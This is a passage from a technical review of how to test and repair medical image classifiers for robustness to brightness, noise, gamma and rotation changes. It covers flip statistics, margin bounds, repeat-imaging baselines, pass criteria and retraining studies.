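| Task | Test images | Unaltered accuracy | Brightness +20% | Contrast +20% |
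|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental conditions | 1,026 | 99.7% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| Suspicious oral lesions | 141 | 95.7% | 87.9% | 83.6% |

*An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses photographs of the tongue and face to detect narrowed heart arteries. The model's results reportedly changed very little under 20% jitter.

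Sample size limits both results. For the oral lesions, losses of 8 and 12 points amount to about 11 and 17 additional errors. The 95% interval for accuracy after the contrast change runs from 77% to 89%. The coronary model was 82.5% accurate on its external test set of 200 participants. The interval is about 5 points in each direction, so a loss of 2 or 3 points would be hard to detect without a paired comparison.

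The dental result is more reliable, and it narrows the flip rate to a small range. The model was wrong on only about 3 of the 1,026 unaltered photographs, so almost every flip must have gone from right to wrong. The brightness change therefore flipped between 84 and 90 decisions, or 8% to 9%.

The size of the change may also differ. Abdian and colleagues list a fixed increase of 20%, whereas "jitter" usually means a random draw. If the draws are spread evenly between −20% and +20%, the average size of the change is only 10%. Training matters too, and the dental and oral networks were trained with brightness and contrast changes of up to 10%, well below those in the test.

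The dental and oral networks normalise every photograph with the same fixed mean and standard deviation, so their preprocessing did not remove brightness changes. However, the gap between their results on altered and unaltered images may be overstated. The researchers removed exact duplicate files before dividing the photographs into training and test sets, but this check would miss resized or recompressed copies. If such copies remained, the networks may have recognised some of the unaltered test photographs from training, which would inflate the 99.7%.

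Changing an image's brightness or contrast directly alters some of the coronary model's inputs. Besides the output of a neural network, the model uses the average red, green and blue values of the tongue and face and several measures of texture. Zhao and colleagues found that these colour and texture values were the most influential inputs. Without clipping, a 20% increase in brightness raises each colour average by 20%. A 20% increase in contrast raises one of the texture measures by roughly 44%, because that measure depends on squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

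A model that relies on colour averages would probably react to altered images. But if the software calculated the averages from the original photographs and altered only the images given to the neural network, these most influential inputs would have stayed the same. A tester could check this by comparing the averages before and after the change.

The photographs also came from a sealed box with fixed camera settings and illumination held within 10%. A 20% change should not occur in that box, so stability under it matters little there. It would matter for home monitoring, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a use, because people taking photographs with a phone at home don't have that control over the light.

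### The same noise with opposite results

Four of these studies added Gaussian noise, more than used any other perturbation. The table gives the noise's standard deviation as a share of the range from black to white. For the last three rows, this assumes that the researchers used pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Study | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 0.024 | Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.3% |
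| Abdian and colleagues, dental | 0.05 | Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 32.2% |
| Dong and colleagues, winner | 0.1 to 0.2 in about half the images, plus scaling and shifting | mAP fell from 0.585 to 0.529 |
| Mansur and colleagues, RadJEPA | 0.5 | AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.64 |

The strongest noise had the smallest effect. Differences between the measures probably don't fully explain this, although mAP and AUC can change little even when many predictions flip. Where the noise was added probably matters too. Lin and colleagues added it to the 240 × 240 crop that the network receives, so no later step could weaken it. The competition teams' classifiers used images between 224 and 768 pixels wide. If the organisers added noise to the full-size radiographs, shrinking them would have averaged much of it away.

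Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would almost obscure a radiograph, yet three of the four encoders showed little change. The fourth, I-JEPA, dropped from an AUC of 0.65 to 0.54, so the noise did reach at least one model. The tensors at each encoder's input should be compared to check that it also reached the other three before they are called robust.

The choice between grey and coloured noise also changes the result. Lin and colleagues' network takes three colour channels, which are identical for a radiograph. Accuracy fell to 77.3% with grey noise, which is the same in every channel, but only to 82.2% with coloured noise, which is drawn separately for each channel. They suggest that the network is less sensitive to coloured noise because it was trained only on grey images. A simpler explanation is that the network's first layer adds the channels together, so independent noise partly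 cancels. Averaging three independent draws divides the standard deviation by √3, or about 1.7. This fits the results at milder settings well, where coloured noise with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels gave 89.7% accuracy and grey noise with a standard deviation of 2 gave 89.1%.

The dental result is the most extreme. The model scored 32.2%, little better than the 27% it would have scored by answering "ulcers" for every photograph. Noise of 0.05 is about 13 levels out of 255, which makes a photograph grainy but should not hide a missing tooth. Either the model is extremely sensitive to grain or the software added far more noise than intended, and looking at a few of the altered photographs would show which.

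## When a flip is evidence of brittleness

A flip under a label-preserving change shows that the classifier gave at least one wrong answer, but it doesn't show why. The score may have been so close to the threshold that almost any difference between two images would have changed the decision. A classifier is brittle if it flips more often than near-threshold cases and ordinary repeat imaging would explain. To judge that, the tester first needs to know how far each score was from the threshold before the change.

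### How far the score had to move

The sigmoid function squeezes large differences together near 0 and 1, so logits are a better scale for the margin. For a score p and an operating point t:

margin = | ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t)) |

At an operating point of 0.5, the last term is zero. A score of 0.52 is 0.08 logits from the boundary, and a score of 0.95 is 2.94 logits away. A flip from 0.95 needs a change 37 times as large as a flip from 0.52, so it is far stronger evidence that the classifier overreacted. But at an operating point of 0.9, a score of 0.95 would be only 0.75 logits from the boundary.

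With several competing classes, the margin γ is the gap between the two largest logits. Kalita and Singh prove how much the logits must change before the top class can change. Suppose class A is ahead on the original image and class B wins on the variant. A was ahead of B by at least γ, so the changes in their logits, Δ_A and Δ_B, must satisfy

Δ_B − Δ_A ≥ γ

For any two numbers, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²). It follows that

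γ ≤ |Δ_A| + |Δ_B| ≤ √2 × √(Δ_A² + Δ_B²) ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the summed squared changes over all classes. A flip therefore requires the margin to be at most √2 times the size of the logit change.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have a margin of 1. The smallest change that can flip this prediction lowers the top logit by 0.5 and raises the next one by 0.5, so ‖Δ‖ = 0.71. Raising all three logits by 1 is a larger change, with ‖Δ‖ = 1.73, but it leaves the prediction the same.

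Some networks produce much larger logits than others, so a margin of 3 may be safe in one and not in another. Kalita and Singh therefore measure how far a network's logits usually move. They apply a fixed set of perturbations to 1,000 unlabelled images and record √2 times the largest logit change for each image. The 951st smallest value becomes the cutoff, and any new image with a margin above it counts as certified. If new images come from the same source as the 1,000, at most 5% of them should be both certified and flipped by one of those perturbations.

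In 84 runs, the highest such share was 0.3%. But the method certified only 23% of images on average, and as few as 1.2% for convolutional networks on one dataset of small photographs. It also does not cover perturbations outside the set.

### Instability as a sign of error

If unstable predictions were more often wrong, a hospital could use flips to pick out individual images for human review. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with what they call the Decision Consistency Framework. It applies six mild operators to each image: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is

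C = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − D)

where S is the share of operators that leave the predicted class unchanged and D is the average change in the top probability. If five of the six operators preserve the prediction and the top probability changes by 0.10 on average, C is 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.87.

They compared this score with plain confidence, the highest softmax probability on the unperturbed image. The AUC here is the chance that a correct prediction has a higher score than an incorrect one. The comparison covers 201 evaluations, each a combination of network, dataset and random seed.

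| Networks | Evaluations | AUC of plain confidence | AUC of consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained on the test's own kind of photograph | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Networks with five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

In a frozen network, only the final layer learns the new task. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was worse by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

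The flip inequality suggests a reason. Whether an image flips depends on its margin and on how far its logits move, and the unperturbed output already contains the margin. Instability can therefore add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting images into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

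Earlier work on medical images supports this. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence and error-detection scores across six types of imaging, and none consistently beat the softmax baseline.

A flip from a high score can still be strong evidence of brittleness despite one of Kalita and Singh's results. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share of operators that preserved the prediction had an AUC of only 0.508 for finding errors. Very few of these predictions flip, so most tie at the top value, which pulls the AUC towards 0.5. The AUC also measures whether the original answer was wrong, but a flip exposes a fault in the classifier even if that answer was right, because the answer to the variant is then wrong.

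### When confidence is misleading

Kalita and Singh found that consistency outperformed confidence on small photographs with added noise, where the average confidence of the 14 networks they tested exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. For the four kinds of noise, the consistency score had an AUC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the confidence margin. A score based on the blur operator alone had an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise.

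The consistency score's advantage on noisy photographs did not extend to other types of damage. On blurred photographs, the score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. A hospital would therefore need to know that noise was the problem before relying on consistency.

Deliberate attacks gave the largest difference. For attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2 out of 255, the consistency score separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37. A value below 0.5 means the networks were usually more confident on the attacked images. These attackers did not know about the consistency check. When Kalita and Singh built an attack also designed to keep the prediction stable, with a per-pixel limit of 4 out of 255, the AUC of the consistency score fell to 0.09. That attack changed only 6% of predictions, compared with 98% for the ordinary version.

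All the medical evidence here comes from one dataset, OCTMNIST, which contains 28 × 28-pixel retinal scans. Its flip rates differ sharply from those for CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs of almost the same size.

| Operator | Retinal scans | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 21.9% | 6.1% |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
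| JPEG, quality 75 | 2.3% | 21.7% |
| Rotation, 2° | 0% (no-op) | 9.8% |

JPEG compression flipped the most predictions on the photographs but very few on the scans, so flip rates on photographs are a poor predictor of flip rates on medical images.

Kalita and Singh also didn't establish that the retinal variants were label-preserving. To check their operators, they had a vision-language model classify 360 perturbed and 60 unperturbed photographs, and it gave the original class every time. None of the photographs were retinal scans, and no human reader took part. Blur on a scan this small may hide the thin layers and small deposits that decide the diagnosis, so some of the 14.9% may not be classifier errors.

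### Rotation sensitivity in chest radiographs

A study of chest radiographs reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, argue that sensitivity to rotation reveals confident errors that ordinary confidence scores miss. Their method works as follows:

1. Rotate each radiograph by −30°, −15°, 15° and 30°.
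2. Pass the original and the four variants through RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs that turns each image into 768 numbers.
3. Add up the distances between the original's numbers and those of each variant.
4. Divide the images into four groups by this total, with limits taken from a separate set of images.

They then tested three classifiers for four findings on 42,918 radiographs, using an operating point of 0.5. In the most rotation-sensitive group, sensitivity to disease was 0.2 to 0.3 lower than in more stable groups, but AUC and average confidence were higher. For pleural effusion, the classifier built on RAD-DINO gave these results in the two most rotation-sensitive groups.

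| Group | Effusions found | AUC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | 78.9% | 0.883 | 0.817 |
| Most rotation-sensitive quarter | 60.8% | 0.925 | 0.906 |

Shu and colleagues describe the predictions in the last row as overconfident and unstable, but their figures suggest that the classifier made fewer errors in the most sensitive quarter than in the third. They report the average confidence for images with an effusion, images without one and all images together, which implies that about 22% of images in the third quarter and 6% in the most sensitive quarter showed an effusion. Combined with the published precision, these shares imply that the classifier missed roughly 45 effusions and raised 130 false alarms per 1,000 images in the third quarter, compared with about 25 missed effusions and 30 false alarms in the most sensitive quarter.

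The group with the highest confidence therefore had about a third as many errors. Its confidence was higher mainly on images without an effusion, which the classifier usually got right. On images with an effusion, its average confidence was 0.781, slightly below the 0.795 in the third quarter.

The low sensitivity is still a problem for patients whose effusions were missed. But the high AUC shows that the classifier ranked this group's images well, which suggests that the 0.5 threshold was too high for them. Shu and colleagues resampled the other groups to match the disease rate of the group most sensitive to rotation, and the gap remained. Resampling could hardly have closed it, because sensitivity is calculated only from images with the disease and so doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The group most sensitive to rotation was also younger, with an average age of 54 compared with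 65 in the most stable group, so the rotation score may partly reflect the type of patient.

The two studies do not conflict, because only Kalita and Singh compared consistency with confidence as a way of ranking errors. A direct test would compare error rates between rotation-sensitive and stable chest radiographs that the model classifies with equal margins. It should also use smaller angles, since a 30° tilt is far more than ordinary positioning would produce.

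### Diagnosing a flip

A tester can check five explanations for a flip in a fixed order. The order matters because a finding that has disappeared from the image or a software fault would make the later comparisons meaningless.

| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | Qualified readers can no longer see the finding in the variant |
| Pipeline fault | The decision also changes without a perturbation, or the input changes by an amount the formula does not predict |
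| Near-threshold case | Repeat images with a similar margin flip about as often |
| Score drift | Most scores move in the same direction, and a new threshold restores the decision |
| Brittleness | The flips exceed the repeat-imaging rate and remain after the other checks |

Blinded readers determine whether the diagnosis has changed. To check for a pipeline fault, the tester can run the same unperturbed file twice. Commercial products do not always give the same result both times. In *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same software to analyse 398 stored images of breast lumps twice, at least four weeks apart. Seven results changed (1.8%), all from "possibly benign" to "possibly malignant". Five of those lumps were benign and two were malignant.

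Liang and colleagues attribute the seven changes to the system itself, but slightly different clicks may have caused them all. An operator placed the cursor on the lump by hand each time, and the software used that position to find the lump's outline. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by reusing saved cursor coordinates. Either way, a 2% flip rate under a gamma change would be weak evidence that this product is brittle.

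Software that relies on a language model can vary more between runs. *RadMatch* (2026) describes a program that counts errors in radiology reports. With its randomness setting at zero, the program gave the same count in every run for 99.5% of the report pairs in two test sets but only 76% in a third.

### Repeat imaging as the reference rate

Two images of the same patient from the same visit show how much a classifier's decision varies when the disease has not changed. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, measured this for several binary classification tasks. The classifiers assigned the two images to different classes in 22% of cases for breast density, 23% for cervical precancer and 31% for an eye disease of premature babies. The eye images included views that the model had not seen in training, which may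 have raised that rate. The scores varied most near the boundary between classes.

*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* reports a similar rate for a classifier with three classes: normal, indeterminate, and precancer or worse. The classifier assigned different classes to two photographs from the same visit for 198 of 920 women (22%). Most changes were between neighbouring classes, and only 23 women (2.5%) moved between normal and precancer or worse. In the melanoma study by Young and colleagues, repeat photographs also changed the decision for 30% of lesions.

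A classifier that also flips often between repeat images may still be brittle. In the study by Lemay and colleagues, one precancerous cervix scored 0.01 on one photograph and 0.98 on another from the same day. That is a logit change of 8.5, far too large for a near-threshold case. Repeat imaging shows whether the perturbation adds instability beyond what already occurs in the clinic, and it can also reveal brittleness without any perturbation.

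The comparison works best within groups of images with similar margins. In the earlier hypothetical example, 60 of 1,000 radiographs flipped at gamma 1.25. Suppose readers can no longer see the effusion in 6 of them, and the pipeline passes its checks. The tester then compares the other 54 flips with repeat radiographs from the same hospital.

| Margin in logits | Radiographs | Flips at gamma 1.25 | Flip rate between repeats | Flips expected at that rate |
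|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 78 | 34 | 40% | 31 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 148 | 12 | 6% | 9 |
| Over 1.5 | 768 | 8 | 0.3% | 2 |

Below a margin of 1.5, gamma flips hardly more radiographs than a repeat exposure would. Above it, gamma flips eight, where the tester would expect about two from repeat exposures. If the repeat rate is accurate, chance would produce eight or more flips in only about 0.3% of tests. But estimating a repeat flip rate as low as 0.3% takes many hundreds of repeat pairs, and hospitals can't X-ray patients again just to test software. They have to use existing repeats, which were often taken because the earlier image was poor.

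### Score drift or brittleness

Score drift is a shift of most scores in the same direction. It can flip many decisions at a fixed threshold while the AUC stays steady, as in most of the tests by Islam and colleagues. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* explains that developers often fix an operating point in advance, assuming that later patients' images will resemble the validation data.

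*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that an AI system initially flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, above the target. After the researchers changed the operating point, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 both in use and in the earlier study on stored images, so ranking was not the problem. But the groups of women varied from week to week, which may explain part of the fall.

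*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one algorithm on images from three devices. Using a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even with these thresholds, the algorithm alone performed worse than the programme's usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

To look for drift, the tester should examine the logit changes of all images, including those that did not flip. If every logit falls by 0.4, lowering the threshold by 0.4 logits undoes every flip. If half the logits rise by 1 and half fall by 1, the average change is zero and no new threshold will help. Real results lie somewhere between these extremes, and a short procedure measures how much of the problem is drift:

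1. Divide the patients into two halves.
2. In one half, find the threshold at which the variants give the same share of positive decisions as the unperturbed images.
3. Apply that threshold to the variants in the other half and count the flips again, including any that it creates.

Repeat exposures should flip decisions about equally often in both directions, but in the gamma example 52 of the 60 flips went from positive to negative. Drift may therefore explain many of the small-margin flips, even though their number is close to the repeat rate. Suppose the average logit fell by 0.4, so that the matching threshold for the darkened radiographs is 0.40 instead of 0.50. A shift that small cannot by itself flip a radiograph with a margin above 1.5. If the new threshold restores one of the eight large-margin decisions, seven flips remain, and the excess over the two expected from repeat imaging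 is the evidence of brittleness.

A flip caused by drift can harm a patient as much as one caused by an erratic network. The cause still matters because a wrong threshold and an erratic network need different fixes.

### Stable but wrong

A classifier that gives every image the same answer never flips, and a trained network can behave almost this way for a rare disease. In Kalita and Singh's retinal test, a frozen ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of scans correctly but kept about 90% of its decisions across the five operators that changed the image. It recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

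The mix of diseases explains part of this. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and normal retinas 47%, whereas the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. The network had learned to favour the common classes. Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding the following amount to each class's logit:

ln(share in the test set) − ln(share in the training set)

This adds ln(0.25 / 0.080) = 1.14 for drusen and subtracts 0.64 for normal retinas. The share of drusen recognised rose from 14% to 53%, averaged over 33 runs with different networks and training methods. The gap between consistency and accuracy shrank by about 40%, and the rest remains unexplained.

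They also produced the same fault on purpose. When they removed 98% of the training photographs for two classes, the network recognised only 9% of the test photographs in those classes but kept 82% of its decisions on them. Measuring accuracy for each class would have revealed the problem, but a flip test would not have.

A perturbation can also change a network's internal values without changing its answer. Wani and colleagues measured these changes in a small vision-language model by comparing its internal values before and after perturbing everyday pictures. Rotation moved the values by 9% of the typical distance between those of two unrelated pictures. Misleading text on the picture moved them by 78% of that distance but changed only 19% of the answers.

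The 78% probably overstates the danger. It comes from free-form answers, so some of the movement may reflect different wording, and the average includes the answers that flipped. Internal numbers can also move without affecting the final layer's output. For a medical classifier, the margin is a more direct warning sign. If a gamma change reduces a radiograph's margin from 3 logits to 0.2, the decision is much easier to flip even though it hasn't changed yet.

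### A change that should alter the answer

A stability test needs a control in which the correct answer changes, because otherwise a model that ignores the image could pass. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* includes such a control. Four vision-language models had to decide whether brain MRI scans from 90 patients showed a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, or a metastasis, which has spread from another organ. They could also answer "unsure". The researchers then removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it and asked again.

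The correct response was now "unsure", which the neuroradiologist gave for all 30 shortened scans in the blinded reading. The models often still named a tumour. The table compares how often they did so with how often their answers flipped when the researchers reversed the slice order, which should not change the diagnosis. T1 here means scans taken after an injection of contrast agent, and T2 scans show swelling especially well.

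| Model | T1: flips after reversal | T1: tumour named without tumour slices | T2: flips after reversal | T2: tumour named without tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 11.1% | 58.9% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 26.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% | 31.1% | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% | 76.1% | 48.9% | 27.8% |

Every model flipped less often on T1 scans than on T2 scans, but every model also named a tumour without evidence more often on T1 scans. A tester who looked only at flips would have judged the T1 results safer. Part of the difference arises because the models answered "unsure" more often on T2 scans, even when the tumour was visible. MedGemma did so for 34.4% of complete T2 scans and 2.3% of complete T1 scans.

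Some of the unsupported diagnoses may reflect a tendency to answer rather than abstain. When the researchers explicitly told GPT-5.4 to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, the share of T1 scans on which it named a tumour fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. It answered "unsure" almost no more often on complete scans, so the instruction did not simply make it abstain more in general.

An ordinary classifier usually has no "unsure" option, so its control needs to be an edit that clearly reverses the correct answer. For example, if a tester removes an effusion from a radiograph and blinded readers confirm that it is gone, the decision should change from positive to negative. The tester should also edit a healthy area of other radiographs in the same way. If those decisions change too, the classifier may be reacting to the editing itself.

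## Pass criteria, repair and retesting

The tester should set the pass criteria before running the classifier. A tester who has already seen the results can easily drop a severity level on which the classifier did badly, or decide that a 3% flip rate is tolerable.

### Fixing the criterion before the run

Suppose a hospital wants to test a classifier that flags bleeding on head CT. The classifier normally uses a brain window with a centre of 40 HU and a width of 80 HU. The hospital might fix these rules in advance:

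| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Variants that count | Centre 50 HU, and width 100 HU, both approved by readers |
| New missed bleeds | Upper 95% limit of at most 2% of the bleeds detected on the original scans |
| New false alarms | Upper 95% limit of at most 5% of the scans correctly called negative |
| Subgroups | Each scanner manufacturer, age group and sex must meet both limits |

A centre of 30 HU would turn everything above 70 HU white, including some fresh blood. The hospital can still run and report that variant, but the result should not determine whether the classifier passes.

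Flips in the two directions need separate limits because a missed bleed can kill a patient, whereas a false alarm takes up some of a radiologist's time. A single limit on all flips would count both errors equally. Among 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, these limits would allow up to 2 new missed bleeds and 45 new false alarms.

The rule applies to the upper confidence limit because the observed rate may be low by luck. Suppose the classifier detects 300 bleeds on the original scans, each from a different patient, and 6 of them flip to negative on a variant. The observed rate is exactly 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the classifier fails. It would also fail with a one-sided 95% limit, which would be 3.9%. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft from the US regulator of medical devices, also recommends comparing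 a confidence limit with a goal set in advance. It describes conclusions based only on the observed value as generally unacceptable in the main analysis.

This rule makes the size of the test set important.

| Detected bleeds | Most flips that still pass | Chance of passing if the true flip rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Fails even with none | 0% |
| 300 | 1 | 20% |
| 600 | 5 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 70% |

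With 300 bleeds, a classifier twice as stable as the limit requires would still fail the test four times out of five. The hospital should calculate the chance of failing before collecting images, because raising the limit after a failure would defeat its purpose.

The same problem applies to subgroups. A group with fewer than about 190 detected bleeds cannot meet a 2% limit even if nothing flips. The hospital can collect more scans or set a looser limit for small groups in advance, such as 4%, which a group with 100 bleeds and no flips would meet. Otherwise it should list the group as "not established" instead of letting it pass. The FDA is more lenient in its draft, and expects a subgroup to be large enough for a statistical conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group.

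Requiring a classifier to pass every check raises the chance that a good classifier fails, without raising the chance that a bad one passes. If a classifier has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent checks, it has a 66% chance of passing all eight. A short list of clinically important variants is therefore better than a long list of every variant the software can produce.

### Matching the repair to the cause

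If the classifier fails, the right repair depends on why its decisions flipped.

| Cause | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sites prepare images differently | Standardise preprocessing | The network may need retraining on the new input |
| Most scores drift in one direction | Reset the threshold | More errors on images that have not drifted |
| The network overreacts to a plausible change | Train with that perturbation | Improvement only on the trained changes |
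| Scores fluctuate erratically | Average over several variants | Drift remains |
| Some cases stay unstable | Send them to a reader | Extra work, and hard cases missing from the statistics |

Standardising preprocessing is the simplest repair if one site's software differs from the format used in training. For CT, this means applying the same window function to HU values at every site. If the developer instead adds a new step, such as min-max scaling, the network receives inputs unlike its training images and has to be retrained or at least revalidated.

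A new threshold should apply only where the drift occurs. In the earlier gamma example, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 suited the darkened radiographs. At a hospital with normal radiographs, the same change would classify every score between 0.40 and 0.50 as positive and add false alarms.

### Training with the perturbation

In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (2024), Chuah, Yan and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on children's chest radiographs of 28 × 28 pixels. They then retrained each network with half of the training images altered, a tenth of the training set by each of five changes: noise, contrast, blur, rotation and tilt. Each change had a 50% chance of affecting each test image, so some images received several.

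Retraining lowered the average error rate on these images by 9.86 percentage points. All ten networks improved, since the p-value of 0.000977 equals 1/1,024, the smallest the statistical test can give for ten pairs. On breast ultrasound images, the error rate fell by 5.15 points, or about 8 of the 156 test images. In separate runs that each used one kind of change, altering 20% of the training images did not noticeably reduce accuracy on unaltered radiographs.

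These are changes in accuracy, so the number of flips is unknown. Some settings were also extreme, with rotations of up to 90° and a contrast factor of 3.3, and Chuah and colleagues do not describe a reader check.

Training on perturbed images may not be enough to repair a classifier. Young and colleagues (2021) tested a melanoma classifier whose training already included rotation and changes in brightness and contrast, yet such changes still flipped some of its decisions. They suggest that training covers only a few of the infinitely many possible versions of an image. Another likely reason is that ordinary training rewards correct answers without requiring equal scores for different versions of the same image, so the score of a lesion near the threshold can still cross it.

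Mansur and colleagues trained directly for equal outputs on original and altered images. They left four chest X-ray encoders unchanged and retrained only the small network on top, using each radiograph and copies altered at the strongest setting of each perturbation. The training penalised wrong answers on either version and any difference between the network's internal values for the two. The table gives the AUC on altered images before and after this repair.

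| Encoder | Brightness × 2.2 | Contrast × 2.5 | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| X-WIN | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
| RadJEPA | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
| I-JEPA | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.70 |

Part of this improvement is probably unrelated to robustness. After the repair, I-JEPA scored 0.70 on attacked images, higher than the 0.65 it had scored on unaltered images before the repair. The extra 200 rounds of training may have improved the classifier in general. The test images may also differ, since the earlier figures come from 1,000 radiographs and the later ones apparently from 3,000. A fair comparison would give another copy of the small network the same extra training on unaltered images only, and test both copies on the same radiographs.

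RadJEPA's result under brightening did not improve. If an encoder has lost the relevant detail, retraining the layers above it cannot bring that detail back.

### Random windows for CT

For CT, Østmo and colleagues trained liver tumour models with a window centre and width drawn at random around a standard setting. They applied each window to the original HU values, before any clipping, and tested the models on scans from three outside collections. The table gives the overlap between the model's outline and the true tumour, where 1 is perfect.

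| Test scans | No intensity changes in training | Usual changes after clipping (nnU-Net) | Random windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HepaticVessel, all 303 | 0.507 | 0.544 | 0.566 |
| HepaticVessel, 64 with poorly timed contrast agent | 0.365 | 0.431 | 0.450 |
| CRLM, all 197 | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.617 |
| HCC-TACE, all 104 | 0.305 | 0.373 | 0.393 |

This is better evidence than a test on simulated variants because the scans differ from the training data in real ways. Varying the intensities at all produced most of the benefit on the first collection, and random windows added a smaller amount. A second common recipe that changes intensities after clipping lowered the overlap on the CRLM scans from 0.600 to 0.588.

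The results may not apply to a haemorrhage classifier. Outlining a tumour is a different task, and Østmo and colleagues observed poorer performance on scans without contrast agent, the type hospitals usually use to check for bleeding in the head. On the HepaticVessel scans, random windows raised the share of tumours found from 73.5% to 78.5% but lowered the share of detections that were real from 62.4% to 59.7%. A criterion with separate limits for misses and false alarms would show this trade-off.

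### Averaging and referral

Averaging the scores of several variants smooths out erratic jumps but does not correct drift. The effusion radiograph in the earlier example scored 0.66, 0.62, 0.56, 0.45 and 0.31 at gammas from 0.64 to 1.56, an average of 0.52. If the same radiograph arrives already darkened by a gamma of 1.25, applying the same five gammas gives 0.62, 0.56, 0.45, 0.31 and a fifth score below 0.31. The average is then at most 0.45, so with a threshold of 0.50 the decision still flips from positive to negative.

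Young and colleagues found that averaging over altered copies did not raise their melanoma model's AUC. Averaging may still have reduced the flips, which the AUC does not measure.

Referring unstable cases to a reader is safer for those patients, but it can add a lot of work. In the gamma example, 180 of 1,000 radiographs flipped under at least one of four variants. Since confidence usually identifies errors at least as well as consistency does, the hospital should check whether referring the 180 radiographs closest to the threshold would catch more errors. Training a model to decline hard cases is not a proven alternative. Young and colleagues tried one such method, and the resulting model was no better than an ordinarily trained one at choosing which cases to leave to humans.

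Referral can also make a classifier look better than it is. If 60 of the 180 referred radiographs were among the classifier's 100 errors, its accuracy on the remaining 820 would be 95.1%, up from 90%, although the network has not changed. The FDA draft warns about a similar effect when software rejects "low-quality" images that are just difficult. It recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis as if the model had got every rejected case wrong, which would give an accuracy of 78% here.

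### Retesting on changes the developer has not seen

A classifier trained on the same variants used to test it may have learned little beyond those variants. Chuah and colleagues also trained networks on images altered by a deliberate attack. These networks performed better under noise and contrast changes, but their performance on rotated, tilted and blurred images followed the same downward trend as that of networks without such training. Mansur and colleagues trained and tested on the same perturbations at the same strongest settings, so their results cannot show whether the repair works for other perturbations or settings.

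The tester should therefore divide the perturbations before the first run and keep some of them from the developer:

1. Give the developer some settings, such as gammas of 0.80 and 1.25, and hold back others, such as 0.70 and 1.40.
2. Hold back at least one whole family with a similar clinical cause, such as the S-shaped display curve that imitates film.
3. Have readers approve the held-back variants in the same way as the others.
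4. Run the repaired classifier on both sets, using patients whose images played no part in the repair.
5. Measure its accuracy on unaltered images for each diagnosis, and check that it still changes its answer when the finding is removed.

If flips fall from 6% to 1% for gamma but stay at 6% for the film-like curve, the developer has fixed the classifier's response to gamma, not its sensitivity to display processing in general. Step 5 guards against a repair that makes the classifier stable by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Once the developer has used the held-back results for another repair, the next retest needs new settings and new patients.

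The last stage is a test on real, labelled images from scanners not represented in the training data, because no set of perturbations covers every difference between scanners. The FDA draft says that test data should generally come from sites other than those used for development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

### What to report

Another tester needs the following to repeat the work:

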